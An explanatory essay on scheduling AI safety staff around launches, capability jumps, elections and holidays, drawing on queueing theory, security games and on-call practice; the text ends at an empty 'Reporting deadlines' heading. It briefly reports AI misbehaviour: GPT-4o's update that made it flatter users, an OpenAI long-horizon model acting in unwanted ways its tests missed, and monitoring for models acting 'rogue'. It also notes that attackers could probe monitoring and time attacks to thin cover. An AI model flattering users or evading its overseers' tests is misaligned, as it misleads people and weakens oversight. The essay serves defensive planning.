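# Timing AI safety staffing around launches, capability jumps, crises and holidays

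## What safety staff at AI labs do, and when demand on them rises

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build large general-purpose AI models. They employ people to keep those models from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. This work increases around the release of new models and around elections and other crises, and over holidays it falls to the staff who are still working. A lab therefore has to decide how to match its safety capacity (the trained people, tools and authority it has for this work at a given time) to a changing level of risk. A risk window is a limited period in which harm is more likely than at other times, or more likely to go unhandled.

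### Monitoring, red-teaming and incident response

Monitoring means watching how people use a model and how the model behaves, to find misuse or malfunction. Software does most of it. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside conversations with its model Claude, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Each classifier is a version of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or trained to recognise one type of violation. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which is far more than any staff could read. Staff tune the classifiers, search for abuse that shows up only across many conversations, and track attackers on social media and hacker forums.

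Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. A lab's own staff do some of it, and outsiders do a good deal more. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI, the American and British government bodies that test AI models, several successive versions of one of its defences to attack before it released the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past its defences as a whole.

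Incident response covers detecting, assessing, containing and repairing a failure that has already begun. It draws on people whose main job is something else. In its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI describes its response as a joint effort of its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, convenes a panel of outside experts twice a year to grade AI companies.

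These jobs overlap. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates misuse and also red-teams the company's safeguards, according to the RSA Conference speaker biography *Jacob Klein*, so less red-teaming gets done in a week of heavy investigation unless someone else steps in.

### How an alert reaches someone who can stop a model

If a user tries to get Claude to write malware one piece at a time, no person needs to be involved at first. A classifier flags the exchange, and the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply away from the request or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

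Flags also count against the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its enforcement work, violations past a set threshold trigger automatic action or a review. Staff rank the cases that need human review and put them in a queue. Reviewers then decide the doubtful cases and check whether the software got the others right. Serious cases go to investigators. The steps in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* are to work out what the person was doing and how, identify them where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and then improve the classifiers so that the same method fails next time.

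These steps deal with one user or group. If the weakness is in the model itself, anybody could exploit it, so a ban achieves little and the alert has to reach someone who can switch off a feature or withdraw the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations for this purpose, and that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide. It did so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily.

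The early steps on this route take the same amount of time at any hour, including on holidays, but the later steps depend on how quickly someone can find the right person.

### The life of a model

Labs do not publish workloads by stage, so where each kind of work peaks has to be inferred from what the stage involves.

During training, safety staff mostly advise the training teams on which behaviours the model should have, and they test unfinished versions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies specify when testing must happen, usually during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

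Red-teaming peaks in the next stage, internal testing, because a finished model now exists and the company usually has a release date in mind. Testers can have little time. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release, the answers it published were "more than two weeks", although the form also offered "more than three" and "more than five". Testing also creates work for the monitoring staff. Anthropic's testers concluded that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and spread spam, so the company had to build new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts before launching it.

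Internal use, in which the lab's own employees work with the model, follows testing or overlaps with it. Safety staff can be busy at this stage even though no customer has access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, saw it behave in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught, and paused access. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on those failures, built a monitor that follows a whole session and not just single actions, and restored limited access. This required monitoring, incident response and renewed testing when no public launch was near. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also involved models under test. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins, instead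 of afterward as it does now.

In a staged release, the lab gives the model to a small group first and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. Staff monitor each user most closely at this stage because traffic is still light. After general release, use multiplies within days and attackers can freely test the safeguards for the first time. The volume of flagged material and the number of incidents are both likely to peak then, and should fall as staff retrain classifiers and fix the weaknesses found in the first weeks.

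For a single model, demand on safety staff peaks at different times, first for red-teaming and last for incident response. But a large lab works on several models at once, so it is often testing the next model in the weeks after a launch. Where the same people do both kinds of work, as in Anthropic's threat intelligence team, the peaks overlap.

### Four kinds of risk window

Launches are the most regular periods of high demand. A capability jump, in which a new model does markedly more than its predecessor, also raises demand because old safeguards may no longer suffice. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Mythos, in the first half of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, at a cost that could be under $50 a run. Tests and classifiers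 built for less capable models may not work well on a model that can do this. Many labs plan for such jumps by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will test more, add safeguards or pause. A model has its new abilities from the end of training, which may be months before its public release, so demand on safety staff can rise well before the launch.

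Crises create danger from outside events, even when the model hasn't changed. Elections are one example, and staff can prepare for them because the dates are known. For the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. It then added a banner directing people with election questions to an authoritative source. Staff can't prepare this way for wars and terrorist attacks because they don't know when these will happen.

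Holidays differ from launches, capability jumps and crises because they reduce the number of staff available, even if nothing about the model or the world changes. Reviewers, specialists and executives are away, and those who remain may not know the system in question.

So there are two separate causes at work, more danger arriving and less cover to meet it, and a little arithmetic shows why they should be kept apart. Let *λ* be the number of dangerous events that begin each day and *W* the average time, in days, until somebody contains one. The average number of events open at any moment is then

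*L* = *λ* × *W*,

a result that queueing theorists know as Little's law. Take some invented figures. On an ordinary day 12 events begin and each lasts two hours, so on average one is open at a time. In a launch week the number of events triples to 36 a day while the response stays as quick, and three are open at a time. Over a holiday the number stays at 12 but each takes six hours to contain, and again three are open. The exposure is identical and the remedies are not: the launch calls for fewer events, or for more hands if the response is to speed up, while the holiday calls mainly for somebody to answer the phone. And if the lab launches on the eve of the holiday, 36 events a day at six hours each leave nine open at a time. The two causes multiply.

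In practice they also overlap. A launch also lengthens *W* once the review queue fills up, and an attacker who knows that the office is empty over a holiday may choose that week, which raises *λ*. Still, a launch mainly increases danger, while a holiday mainly reduces cover. Capability jumps and crises are mostly like launches, but a jump can also make existing staff less useful because what they know how to recognise is out of date.

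### Numbers, skill and authority

Headcount alone is therefore an incomplete measure of staffing. More reviewers will shorten a queue of spam accounts, but they will not help much in deciding whether a series of chemistry queries adds up to a weapons programme. That needs a specialist, and there may be very few of them. Anthropic lists policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering among the backgrounds in its Safeguards team, and people from one of these fields cannot simply cover for those from another.

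A skilled engineer who correctly diagnoses a dangerous fault at midnight may not have the authority to take the model offline. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Those conditions don't guarantee that someone on duty has permission to halt, and there is little public information about whether anyone does. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment independently of its executives. If only a few senior people can make the decision, their holidays matter more than the reviewers' holidays.

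### Three answers

A lab can handle uneven demand in three ways. It can add surge capacity, which is temporary extra capacity, before each peak it can foresee. It can keep its baseline cover, the lowest level of capacity on duty at any hour of the year, high enough to meet any demand. Or it can schedule risky changes around the staff available, by delaying a launch, widening access more slowly, or declaring a change freeze, a period in which nobody may release new software or a new model version.

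### What labs disclose about their staffing

Almost nobody outside the AI labs knows how many people do safety work there, or when they do it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of technical staff on each of their safety teams. Five of the nine companies it graded completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Of the five, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, all without figures. Z.ai also appears to be the only one that confirmed having a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

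The remaining evidence on staffing is fragmentary. Anthropic named the ten members of its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, but that team does research, and a separate, larger organisation runs the safeguards day to day. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested from a rough estimate that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even the existence of a team can be disputed. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

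Regulation has not filled the gap so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large developers to publish risk assessments, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, as Anthropic summarised it when endorsing the bill, and none of those duties sets or reveals a staffing level. Anthropic's plan for complying does describe how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Nor is there an agreed yardstick for judging such plans. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who put specifications for red-teaming second and playbooks for incident response third among the most cost-effective things the field could still develop. (Three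 of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

As a result, nobody outside a lab can compare its safety staffing in a launch week with its staffing in an ordinary one, or check whether incidents last longer when fewer people are on duty. Direct evidence comes mainly from labs' descriptions of their own procedures and from failures that became public. These failures are a skewed sample, because problems that a well-staffed team catches early don't become public. Measurements of the effects of staffing have to come from fields that keep better records, such as hospitals, on-call engineering and security operations. How well they apply to labs depends on how similar the work is.

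## The case for adding staff before known peaks

Social media companies faced this staffing problem years before AI labs did, mostly over elections. Trust and safety teams, which find and act on abusive content and accounts on online platforms, often hire extra staff and contractors before major civic events, according to Thein (2024) in *Trust & Safety*. Thein, who spent five years building such programmes for large platforms, advises doing this while operations are still normal, because it is harder to get a team working once trouble has started.

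Extra staff should be in place before a known peak because the dangerous period is short. In elections, people who interfere directly with voters generally do so while the polls are open or just before, according to the Integrity Institute's *Elections integrity best practices* (2023), a guide from a non-profit whose members do this work professionally. A post also tends to reach most of its audience before a reviewer has finished with it. A reviewer who starts the day after the vote is therefore too late to help, and one who starts that morning doesn't yet know the rules. The date is usually public well in advance, so a company can have trained people ready for the peak, return them to other work afterwards, and pay for the extra capacity only in the weeks that need it.

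### What platforms do before an election

In September 2018, Facebook opened a war room in Menlo Park, California, ahead of elections in Brazil and the United States. *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time*, which Chakrabarti wrote for the company, describes more than two dozen specialists working together there, from threat intelligence, data science, software engineering, research, community operations and legal. They represented and could call on more than 20,000 people working on safety and security across Facebook. Their screens tracked spam, signs of foreign interference, attempts to stop people voting and reports of content that broke the rules. They had also rehearsed likely threats.

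Chakrabarti gave two examples from the first round of Brazil's presidential election. A false post claiming that protests had moved the vote from October 7 to October 8 began to spread widely. Staff removed it in under an hour and other versions within two. After officials announced the results, Facebook's software detected a rise in hate speech, some of it apparently meant to stir up violence against people from the country's Northeast. Staff removed those posts within two hours of the alerts reaching the war room.

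The room mainly sped up decisions about alerts. An analyst who saw the false date spreading could ask a lawyer or a policy enforcer in the same room whether the post broke the rules, instead of opening a ticket and waiting for another department. The room hardly changed the number of reviewers, since two dozen people are about one in 800 of that workforce. Some surges mainly add authority and coordination, and these can be small.

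Meta, formerly Facebook, still works this way. According to its *How we assess and prepare for global risks*, last updated in April 2024, the company brings staff together in Integrity Product Operations Centers as needed, sometimes before an event begins. During an election, these centres track trends in user reports, content flagged by classifiers, traditional media and tips from outside partners.

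The Integrity Institute recommends that platforms be able to handle more work during peak periods, either by training staff who cover other countries or other kinds of abuse to help, or by bringing in contractors. A medium-sized company might assign a whole product team to a critical election for a set period. The Institute wants decisions on new posts by presidential candidates within an hour, which means naming the decision-maker in advance and writing down how a case reaches that person. It also advises keeping some people free to watch for unexpected threats, since a team that spends the whole peak clearing its queue won't notice them.

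According to the same guide, a platform needs purpose-built ways of detecting, judging and acting on voter suppression attempts to catch them in time, and more reviewers alone will not be enough. A company also can't easily create a team against covert influence operations just for an election, but if it already has one, it can move people there from anti-spam work or from other countries. On this view, a surge draws on skills the company already has, so it works best for a company that was already reasonably well staffed.

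Wars and riots come with less warning. Meta has an internal procedure, the Crisis Policy Protocol, for judging whether such a crisis calls for measures beyond its ordinary rules. It announced the protocol in August 2022, after consulting more than 50 outside experts and following a recommendation from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta's public page, *Crisis Policy Protocol* (January 2023), explains the protocol's purpose and origin but not what triggers or ends it, and Meta has declined to publish the protocol as a stand-alone policy. The protocol gives staff a prepared set of responses, so they don't have to invent them under pressure. Meta's options in high-risk events include limiting how widely content spreads and capping how many messages an account can send, measures it describes as time-limited. Meta can also, without using the protocol, designate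 a place as a Temporary High-Risk Location, which leads to special handling of potentially violent content there.

Every six months, Meta reviews which countries face the highest risk of offline violence, according to *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021). A company can't know when a war will start in Ethiopia, but it can hire Amharic speakers beforehand.

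Deciding when to end a surge is harder than deciding when to start one. Chakrabarti gave an opening month for the 2018 room but no closing date. The Integrity Institute notes that a platform must eventually roll back its election measures or make them permanent, and that it is difficult to decide when the election is over if the loser disputes the result. The National Democratic Institute's *Digital Responses to Crises* (2023), based on discussions with more than fifty people from civil society and industry, recommends that platforms define criteria for standing down and reassess them regularly. After a case about violence in Ethiopia, the Oversight Board asked Meta to assess whether it could maintain the expertise and capacity to review content for the whole of an armed conflict. That would keep the extra staff in place until the danger ended, at an unknown cost. Without such a rule, the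 decision tends to depend on budgets. Thein reports that layoffs frequently follow these build-ups, and Facebook broke up its civic integrity team after the 2020 US election.

### Why two more reviewers can matter so much

How much two extra people help a team of six depends on how busy the six already are. The Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out this relationship in 1917 for telephone exchanges, and call centres still use his formula, now called Erlang C, to decide how many people to put on a shift.

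Suppose that *λ* alerts arrive each hour and that one reviewer can deal with *μ* of them in that time. The workload is *a* = *λ*/*μ*, the average number of reviewers needed just to keep pace. With *c* reviewers on duty, utilisation (the share of available staff time taken up by incoming work) is *ρ* = *a*/*c*. The probability that a new alert finds everybody busy is

*C* = *T* / (*S* + *T*),

where

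*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

and

*T* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) / (1 − *ρ*).

*S* collects the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *T* those in which none is. The mean wait before somebody picks up an alert, counting those that don't wait at all, is then

*Q* = *C* / (*cμ* − *λ*).

The denominator of that fraction is spare capacity, or the number of alerts the team could handle in an hour minus the number that arrive. As spare capacity shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

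An invented team receives 10 alerts an hour, each needing 30 minutes of work. One reviewer handles two an hour, so *a* = 5, and six reviewers can handle 12. *S* is about 91.4 and *T* about 130.2, so *C* is roughly 0.59. Dividing *C* by the spare capacity of two alerts an hour gives an average wait of 0.29 hours, or about 18 minutes. The table shows how the wait changes with the number of alerts or reviewers.

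| Alerts an hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 83% | about 18 minutes |
| 11.5 | 6 | 96% | about 106 minutes |
| 11.5 | 7 | 82% | about 13 minutes |
| 11.5 | 8 | 72% | about 4 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | over 100% | grows for as long as the peak lasts |

A 15% rise in alerts makes the wait six times as long because it uses up three-quarters of the spare capacity. Adding one reviewer brings the wait below its original level, and adding a second brings it down to about four minutes. The best argument for surge capacity is that when a team is close to its limit, a small, temporary increase in staff shortens the wait out of proportion to its cost.

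At 20 alerts an hour, the six reviewers fall behind by eight alerts every hour and end an eight-hour shift with 64 waiting. When arrivals drop back to 10 an hour, the team can clear only two extra alerts an hour, so the backlog would take another 32 hours of continuous work. Eight reviewers could clear it in under 11 hours. The extra work therefore outlasts the peak in traffic, and a lab that releases its extra staff on the day traffic falls does so too early.

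According to the formula, if the team kept eight reviewers all year, they would have no alert to work on for more than a third of their time in an ordinary week of 10 alerts an hour. If the peaks add up to six weeks a year, hiring two temporary reviewers for those weeks would add 12 person-weeks of staffing a year, compared with 104 for two permanent reviewers.

### Where the formula fails

Alerts about AI misuse often arrive in clusters, rather than randomly and independently as Erlang C assumes. When somebody posts a working jailbreak on a forum, hundreds of people may try it the same evening, and clustered arrivals produce longer waits than the formula predicts. But because those alerts share a cause, one engineer may resolve them all by fixing the weakness, which formulas for separate phone calls don't account for.

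The formula's other large assumption is that any reviewer can handle any alert at the same average speed. If a lab has only one biologist, the alerts that need a biologist in effect form a separate queue with a single server, however many generalists are on duty. Newcomers are also slower. Two temporary reviewers who work at half speed add only as much capacity as one experienced colleague, and if each also takes up half of an experienced colleague's time with questions, they add no capacity overall.

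Two further assumptions may make the example look worse than a real peak. The figure of 106 minutes is a long-run average that the queue would take days at that rate to approach, so it suits a busy fortnight after a launch better than a single Election Day. The formula also assumes that staff handle alerts in order of arrival, whereas labs rank theirs. If the software ranks them correctly, serious cases can go first and the long waits fall on trivial ones. Waits still rise steeply as a team runs out of slack, but a lab would have to put in its own arrival records and handling times before using the numbers to set a rota.

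### Surge capacity in law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, includes a version of this idea. Article 36 applies in a crisis, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can then require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures against it and report back. Unlike most company procedures, these measures have a time limit of three months, which the Commission can extend by up to three more.

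Article 48 addresses staffing as part of the voluntary crisis protocols that the Commission can draw up with companies. One listed measure is adapting the resources for jobs such as handling reports and complaints to the needs of the crisis. Each protocol must also set out how participants will decide when to activate it and for how long. Both articles are in force.

In 2024 the Commission issued separate guidelines for elections, which are not ordinarily crises in this sense. It recommends an adequately resourced internal team for each election, with measures in place from between one and six months before the vote until at least a month after it. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that departs from them must be able to show that its own measures work equally well.

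Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed crisis rules in June 2025 with the riots that followed the 2024 Southport murders in mind. Some services where users share content would have to prepare an internal crisis protocol, follow it during a crisis, and analyse their response afterwards. Large services would also have to keep a dedicated channel open for the police. The consultation closed in October 2025, and final decisions are due in 2026. The measures will take effect only after Ofcom puts them into a code of practice and the code goes before Parliament.

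Neither the Act nor Ofcom's proposals set a number of reviewers or a maximum waiting time, so a company with a good plan but too few reviewers could still comply. Legislators wrote these laws with social media and search engines in mind, so how far they apply to an AI lab depends on what its product does.

### What AI labs did for the 2026 midterms

At least two AI labs copied the platforms for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up their first election war room to watch for abuse of their products, 陈 (2026) reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息* for the Shanghai news outlet The Paper.

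More is public about OpenAI's war room, which the company called its Election Operations Center. It was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), citing Politico, which is a clearer closing rule than Facebook published in 2018. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said the center was meant to bring teams together to respond quickly and enforce the company's policies as people voted, which is much the same reasoning as Chakrabarti's. Its remit was wider, though, and included a risk that had no equivalent for a social media company in 2018. Staff were looking for OpenAI's own models acting in a rogue way, as well as misuse by customers, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*.

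Much of the labs' other preparation aimed to prevent incidents, which leaves less for a surge team to do. ChatGPT began to answer requests for pictures of election interference with cartoon-like images, which people are less likely to mistake for photographs. It also drew voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Google both offered election organisations AI tools for finding weaknesses in their software. Google describes its offer in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*.

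Anthropic did much of its election work months ahead. Its report *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that two models current in April, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. They scored lower, at 94% and 90%, in simulated influence operations, where the tester works towards a deceptive campaign over several messages. Before launching Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, the company also tested for the first time whether its models could run such a campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With the safeguards removed, only those two completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic also described its classifiers and threat intelligence team as an "always-on first line of defense", so its war room added to cover that was meant to run all year.

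Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on October 14, 2026, used a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations. It found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues. The company expected both shares to rise. On Election Day they were more than 5% and about 10%, according to *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share of conversations about elections had risen about tenfold within weeks, on a date known in advance.

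Most of those users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, and Anthropic reported that misuse remained rare. In the October sample, requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or two in 100,000. If they had grown as fast as election conversations overall, they would have reached two in 10,000. That is still a tiny share, but a review team sized for the October level would have faced ten times the work, and the hypothetical team of six above could not cope with even twice the work. Whether Anthropic's review queues grew this much is unknown, because the model and the classifiers stop many such requests before a person sees them.

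Other companies disclosed less. Bernard (2026) compared the plans public in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and found that xAI had no clear elections policy and that Meta's election statement didn't mention safeguards for its own AI models. The plans included little about staffing beyond the existence of investigation teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither OpenAI's election statement nor Anthropic's April update gives staff numbers, either regular or extra.

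### Are war rooms publicity?

That silence adds to an old suspicion that war rooms are partly for publicity. They make good photographs, they open when journalists are most interested, and the company running one usually supplies the evidence that it worked. News of OpenAI's centre appeared on October 28, six days before the vote, and the company's election statement, updated on October 20, doesn't mention it. In *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, Newton (2026) called the approach "an old playbook" and asked whether it was working.

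The 2018 record doesn't show whether Facebook's war room was worth the money. Chakrabarti described two successes, both chosen by Facebook, but didn't say how many false posts staff missed or how long removals took before the room opened. The National Democratic Institute found the same gap across the platforms' crisis responses. Companies report how many pieces of content they removed, but outsiders can't judge whether the response was adequate or the money well spent without knowing how large the problem was.

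Defenders of war rooms can reply that a company may want both good press and a faster response, and that the case for the second doesn't depend on press releases. The Integrity Institute, writing for practitioners at smaller platforms with no launch to promote, lists war rooms, whether in person or remote, as one useful option for responding quickly. It gives far more space to preparation such as escalation paths, direct phone numbers for key decision-makers, and records of who decided what. If a company has done that work, the war room is the most visible part of it. The Brazilian example also shows why an hour matters, since a false election date misleads voters before the polls close and a correction two days later comes too late to help them.

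This argument defends the method well but gives little support to any particular war room. A lab could easily supply the missing evidence by publishing how many people it added and from which teams, when they started and stopped, and how long serious alerts waited before, during and after the peak. A lab that set up its room for show would have little to report. Even complete figures would show only that staff responded faster, not that the faster response reduced harm. So far, labs have asked outsiders to take their 2026 war rooms on trust, much as Facebook did with its own in 2018.

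## The case for steady cover all year

One argument for raising baseline cover is that moving staff to the peaks makes the remaining weeks better times to attack. Anyone who followed the news in late October 2026 could work out roughly when OpenAI's election war room would close, since it was to run until officials had counted the votes. That does little harm if the danger ends with the count, but someone who wants to use ChatGPT for fraud or hacking can wait for the war room to close. There are also practical arguments, since a rota that can answer at any hour needs a minimum number of people, however little work comes in, and the rules on reporting AI incidents set deadlines that keep running over weekends.

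### Attackers who watch before they act

Security games are mathematical models of a defender with too few guards and an attacker who studies the guards before choosing a target. They are a kind of Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) defines the security version as one in which the defender divides limited resources among a set of targets and may do so at random, with a fixed probability for each possible arrangement. The attacker learns those probabilities and strikes where the expected gain is greatest, so the defender looks for the probabilities that minimize losses given that response.

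The attacker knows the pattern of cover but not the arrangement on a given day, because the attacker has to plan before the defender settles that day's deployment, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains. Someone who watches an airport for a month can learn that dogs patrol a terminal on half of all mornings without knowing whether they will be there tomorrow. The standard reason for letting the attacker move second, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that the defender has to act every day while the attacker can wait and observe.

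Security agencies have used these models to draw up real schedules. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour. The US Transportation Security Administration tested another system, GUARDS, for possible use at more than 400 airports, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014). These systems mostly protect places, whereas an AI lab also has to protect different weeks of the year. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) is closer to the lab's problem because its attacker chooses both when and where to strike, and can first watch the patrols for any length of time.

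### Ten units of staff and two weeks

Suppose that a lab has 10 units of staff to divide between a launch week and an ordinary week. An attack that meets no defence is worth 3 to the attacker in the launch week, when more people are using the new model, and 2 in the ordinary week. Each unit of staff cuts the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If the lab puts *x* units into the launch week, an attack is worth on average

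3 × (1 − *x*/10) in the launch week, and

2 × *x*/10 in the ordinary week.

The attacker sees the split and picks the better week. Whatever the attacker gains, the lab loses.

| Split (launch : ordinary) | Attack in launch week | Attack in ordinary week | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 0 | 2.0 | ordinary week, 2.0 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | ordinary week, 1.8 |
| 6 : 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | either week, 1.2 |
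| 5 : 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | launch week, 1.5 |

The best split is 6:4, which makes the two weeks equally attractive targets. Moving a unit in either direction makes one of them a better target. Some tilt towards the launch therefore helps, but too much is harmful, and at 9:1 the lab loses more than if it had divided its staff evenly.

Attackers know launch dates and public holidays, and they could test a lab's cover by sending forbidden requests from throwaway accounts and timing how long a ban takes. They still may not know how the lab splits its staff over the year, because outsiders can't read its rota. *The Mysteries of Security Games* accepts that the Stackelberg model is appropriate only if the attacker carries out surveillance and can see what the defender did in the past. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* examines what a defender should do when it doesn't know how much the attacker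 can see.

In this example, the 6:4 split is a safe choice because it limits the loss to 1.2 whatever the attacker knows. If the attacker picks a week by tossing a coin, the lab would do slightly better by putting everyone into the launch week, which lowers the average loss to 1.0. But if the attacker is watching the lab's staffing, the loss would be 2.0. The lab would be risking 0.8 to gain 0.2, which makes sense only if it is more than 80% sure that the attacker isn't watching. The timing of ransomware attacks offers some evidence of how many attackers wait for thin cover.

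The two-week example exaggerates the danger of a surge, because every unit added to one week comes out of the other. In a year with six launch weeks, 46 ordinary weeks and an average of five units a week, the best plan is about 6.5 units in each launch week and 4.8 in each ordinary week. An attack is then worth at most 1.04. If the lab instead puts ten units into every launch week and takes the extra units evenly from the other 46, each ordinary week has about 4.3 units and an attack in one of them is worth 1.13. That is still better for the lab than level cover all year, which allows an attack worth 1.5. A big surge therefore does most harm when the lab takes the staff from just a few weeks. This can easily happen after a launch, if everyone who worked through it takes time off at once.

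Accidents change the answer because their timing doesn't depend on how the lab staffs each week. Suppose that, for each attack, the lab also expects *k* accidents in each of the two weeks, as harmful as attacks and as easy for staff to stop. Starting from 6:4, each further unit moved into the launch week is worth another 0.2 to the attacker but cuts the harm from accidents by 0.1*k*. If *k* is above two, the lab does best with all ten units in the launch week. If accidents are three times as common in launch weeks as in ordinary ones, the threshold is much lower, at a little under one launch-week accident for each attack.

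The jump from 6:4 to 10:0 comes from the assumption that every unit of staff is worth the same ten points. In practice, the first extra reviewer on a busy team shortens the wait much more than the fifth, so a real lab would stop moving staff out of the ordinary week well before none were left. The argument from security games applies best to staff who look for deliberate misuse, and much less to staff who deal with malfunctions, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because malfunctions tend to follow the company's own changes.

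### How many people one seat needs

Large software companies have long kept somebody reachable at every hour in case a service fails. Google's *Being On-Call* describes how the company does this with its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. The engineer on call typically has 5 minutes to respond to an alert on a time-critical service and 30 minutes on a less urgent one.

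Google wants these engineers to spend at least half of their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. Two people, a primary and a secondary, are on call at once. If each engineer is on call one week in four, a team at a single site therefore needs at least eight people. If two sites share the work, Google recommends at least six at each. Two sites in different time zones can hand over to each other so that nobody works nights.

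Google limits the number of incidents as well. An incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs, so a 12-hour shift has room for two at most. Google expects the typical shift to have none. If one component fails every day, something else is likely to break at some point too, which puts the team over the limit. An AI lab that has one incident per shift in ordinary weeks is within the limit, but if a launch triples that number, each 12-hour shift brings 18 hours of work.

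The same rules give a headcount for one seat, meaning a role that somebody must fill at every hour. A 52-week year has 8,736 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 45 weeks, after leave, public holidays and training, supplies 1,800 of them. Filling the seat therefore takes 4.85 people, or five in practice, before any allowance for sickness or overlap between shifts. The number rises quickly if those people also have other work.

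| How people fill one seat | Hours in the seat per person per working week | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| On call by phone, one week in four | varies | 4 |
| At a desk, full time | 40 | 5 |
| At a desk, half of working time | 20 | 10 |
| At a desk, a quarter of working time | 10 | 20 |

A lab needs several such seats because its staff can't all do one another's jobs. To have an engineer, a specialist in biological weapons and someone with the authority to withdraw a model all reachable at any hour, it needs at least 12 people, including four specialists in biological weapons. This may be one reason only one company the Future of Life Institute surveyed, Z.ai, appears to have confirmed having such a roster.

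Temporary staff can't provide round-the-clock cover. Two people hired for a launch fortnight would each have to work 84 hours a week to keep a single seat filled. The rota has to exist already, staffed by permanent employees, and it then covers the quiet weeks as well as the busy ones. A lab that needs this kind of cover therefore has little to gain from hiring for it only at the peaks.

Google's figures are internal rules based on experience, and *Being On-Call* doesn't compare the results of larger and smaller rotas. The figures also come from work where the main problem is usually getting a service running again. An engineer can often tell within minutes that a service is down, but a reviewer may need hours to decide whether a conversation about viruses is dangerous. A lab with alerts like that might need more people per seat than Google does, or might decide that some alerts can wait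 until morning.

### Reporting deadlines

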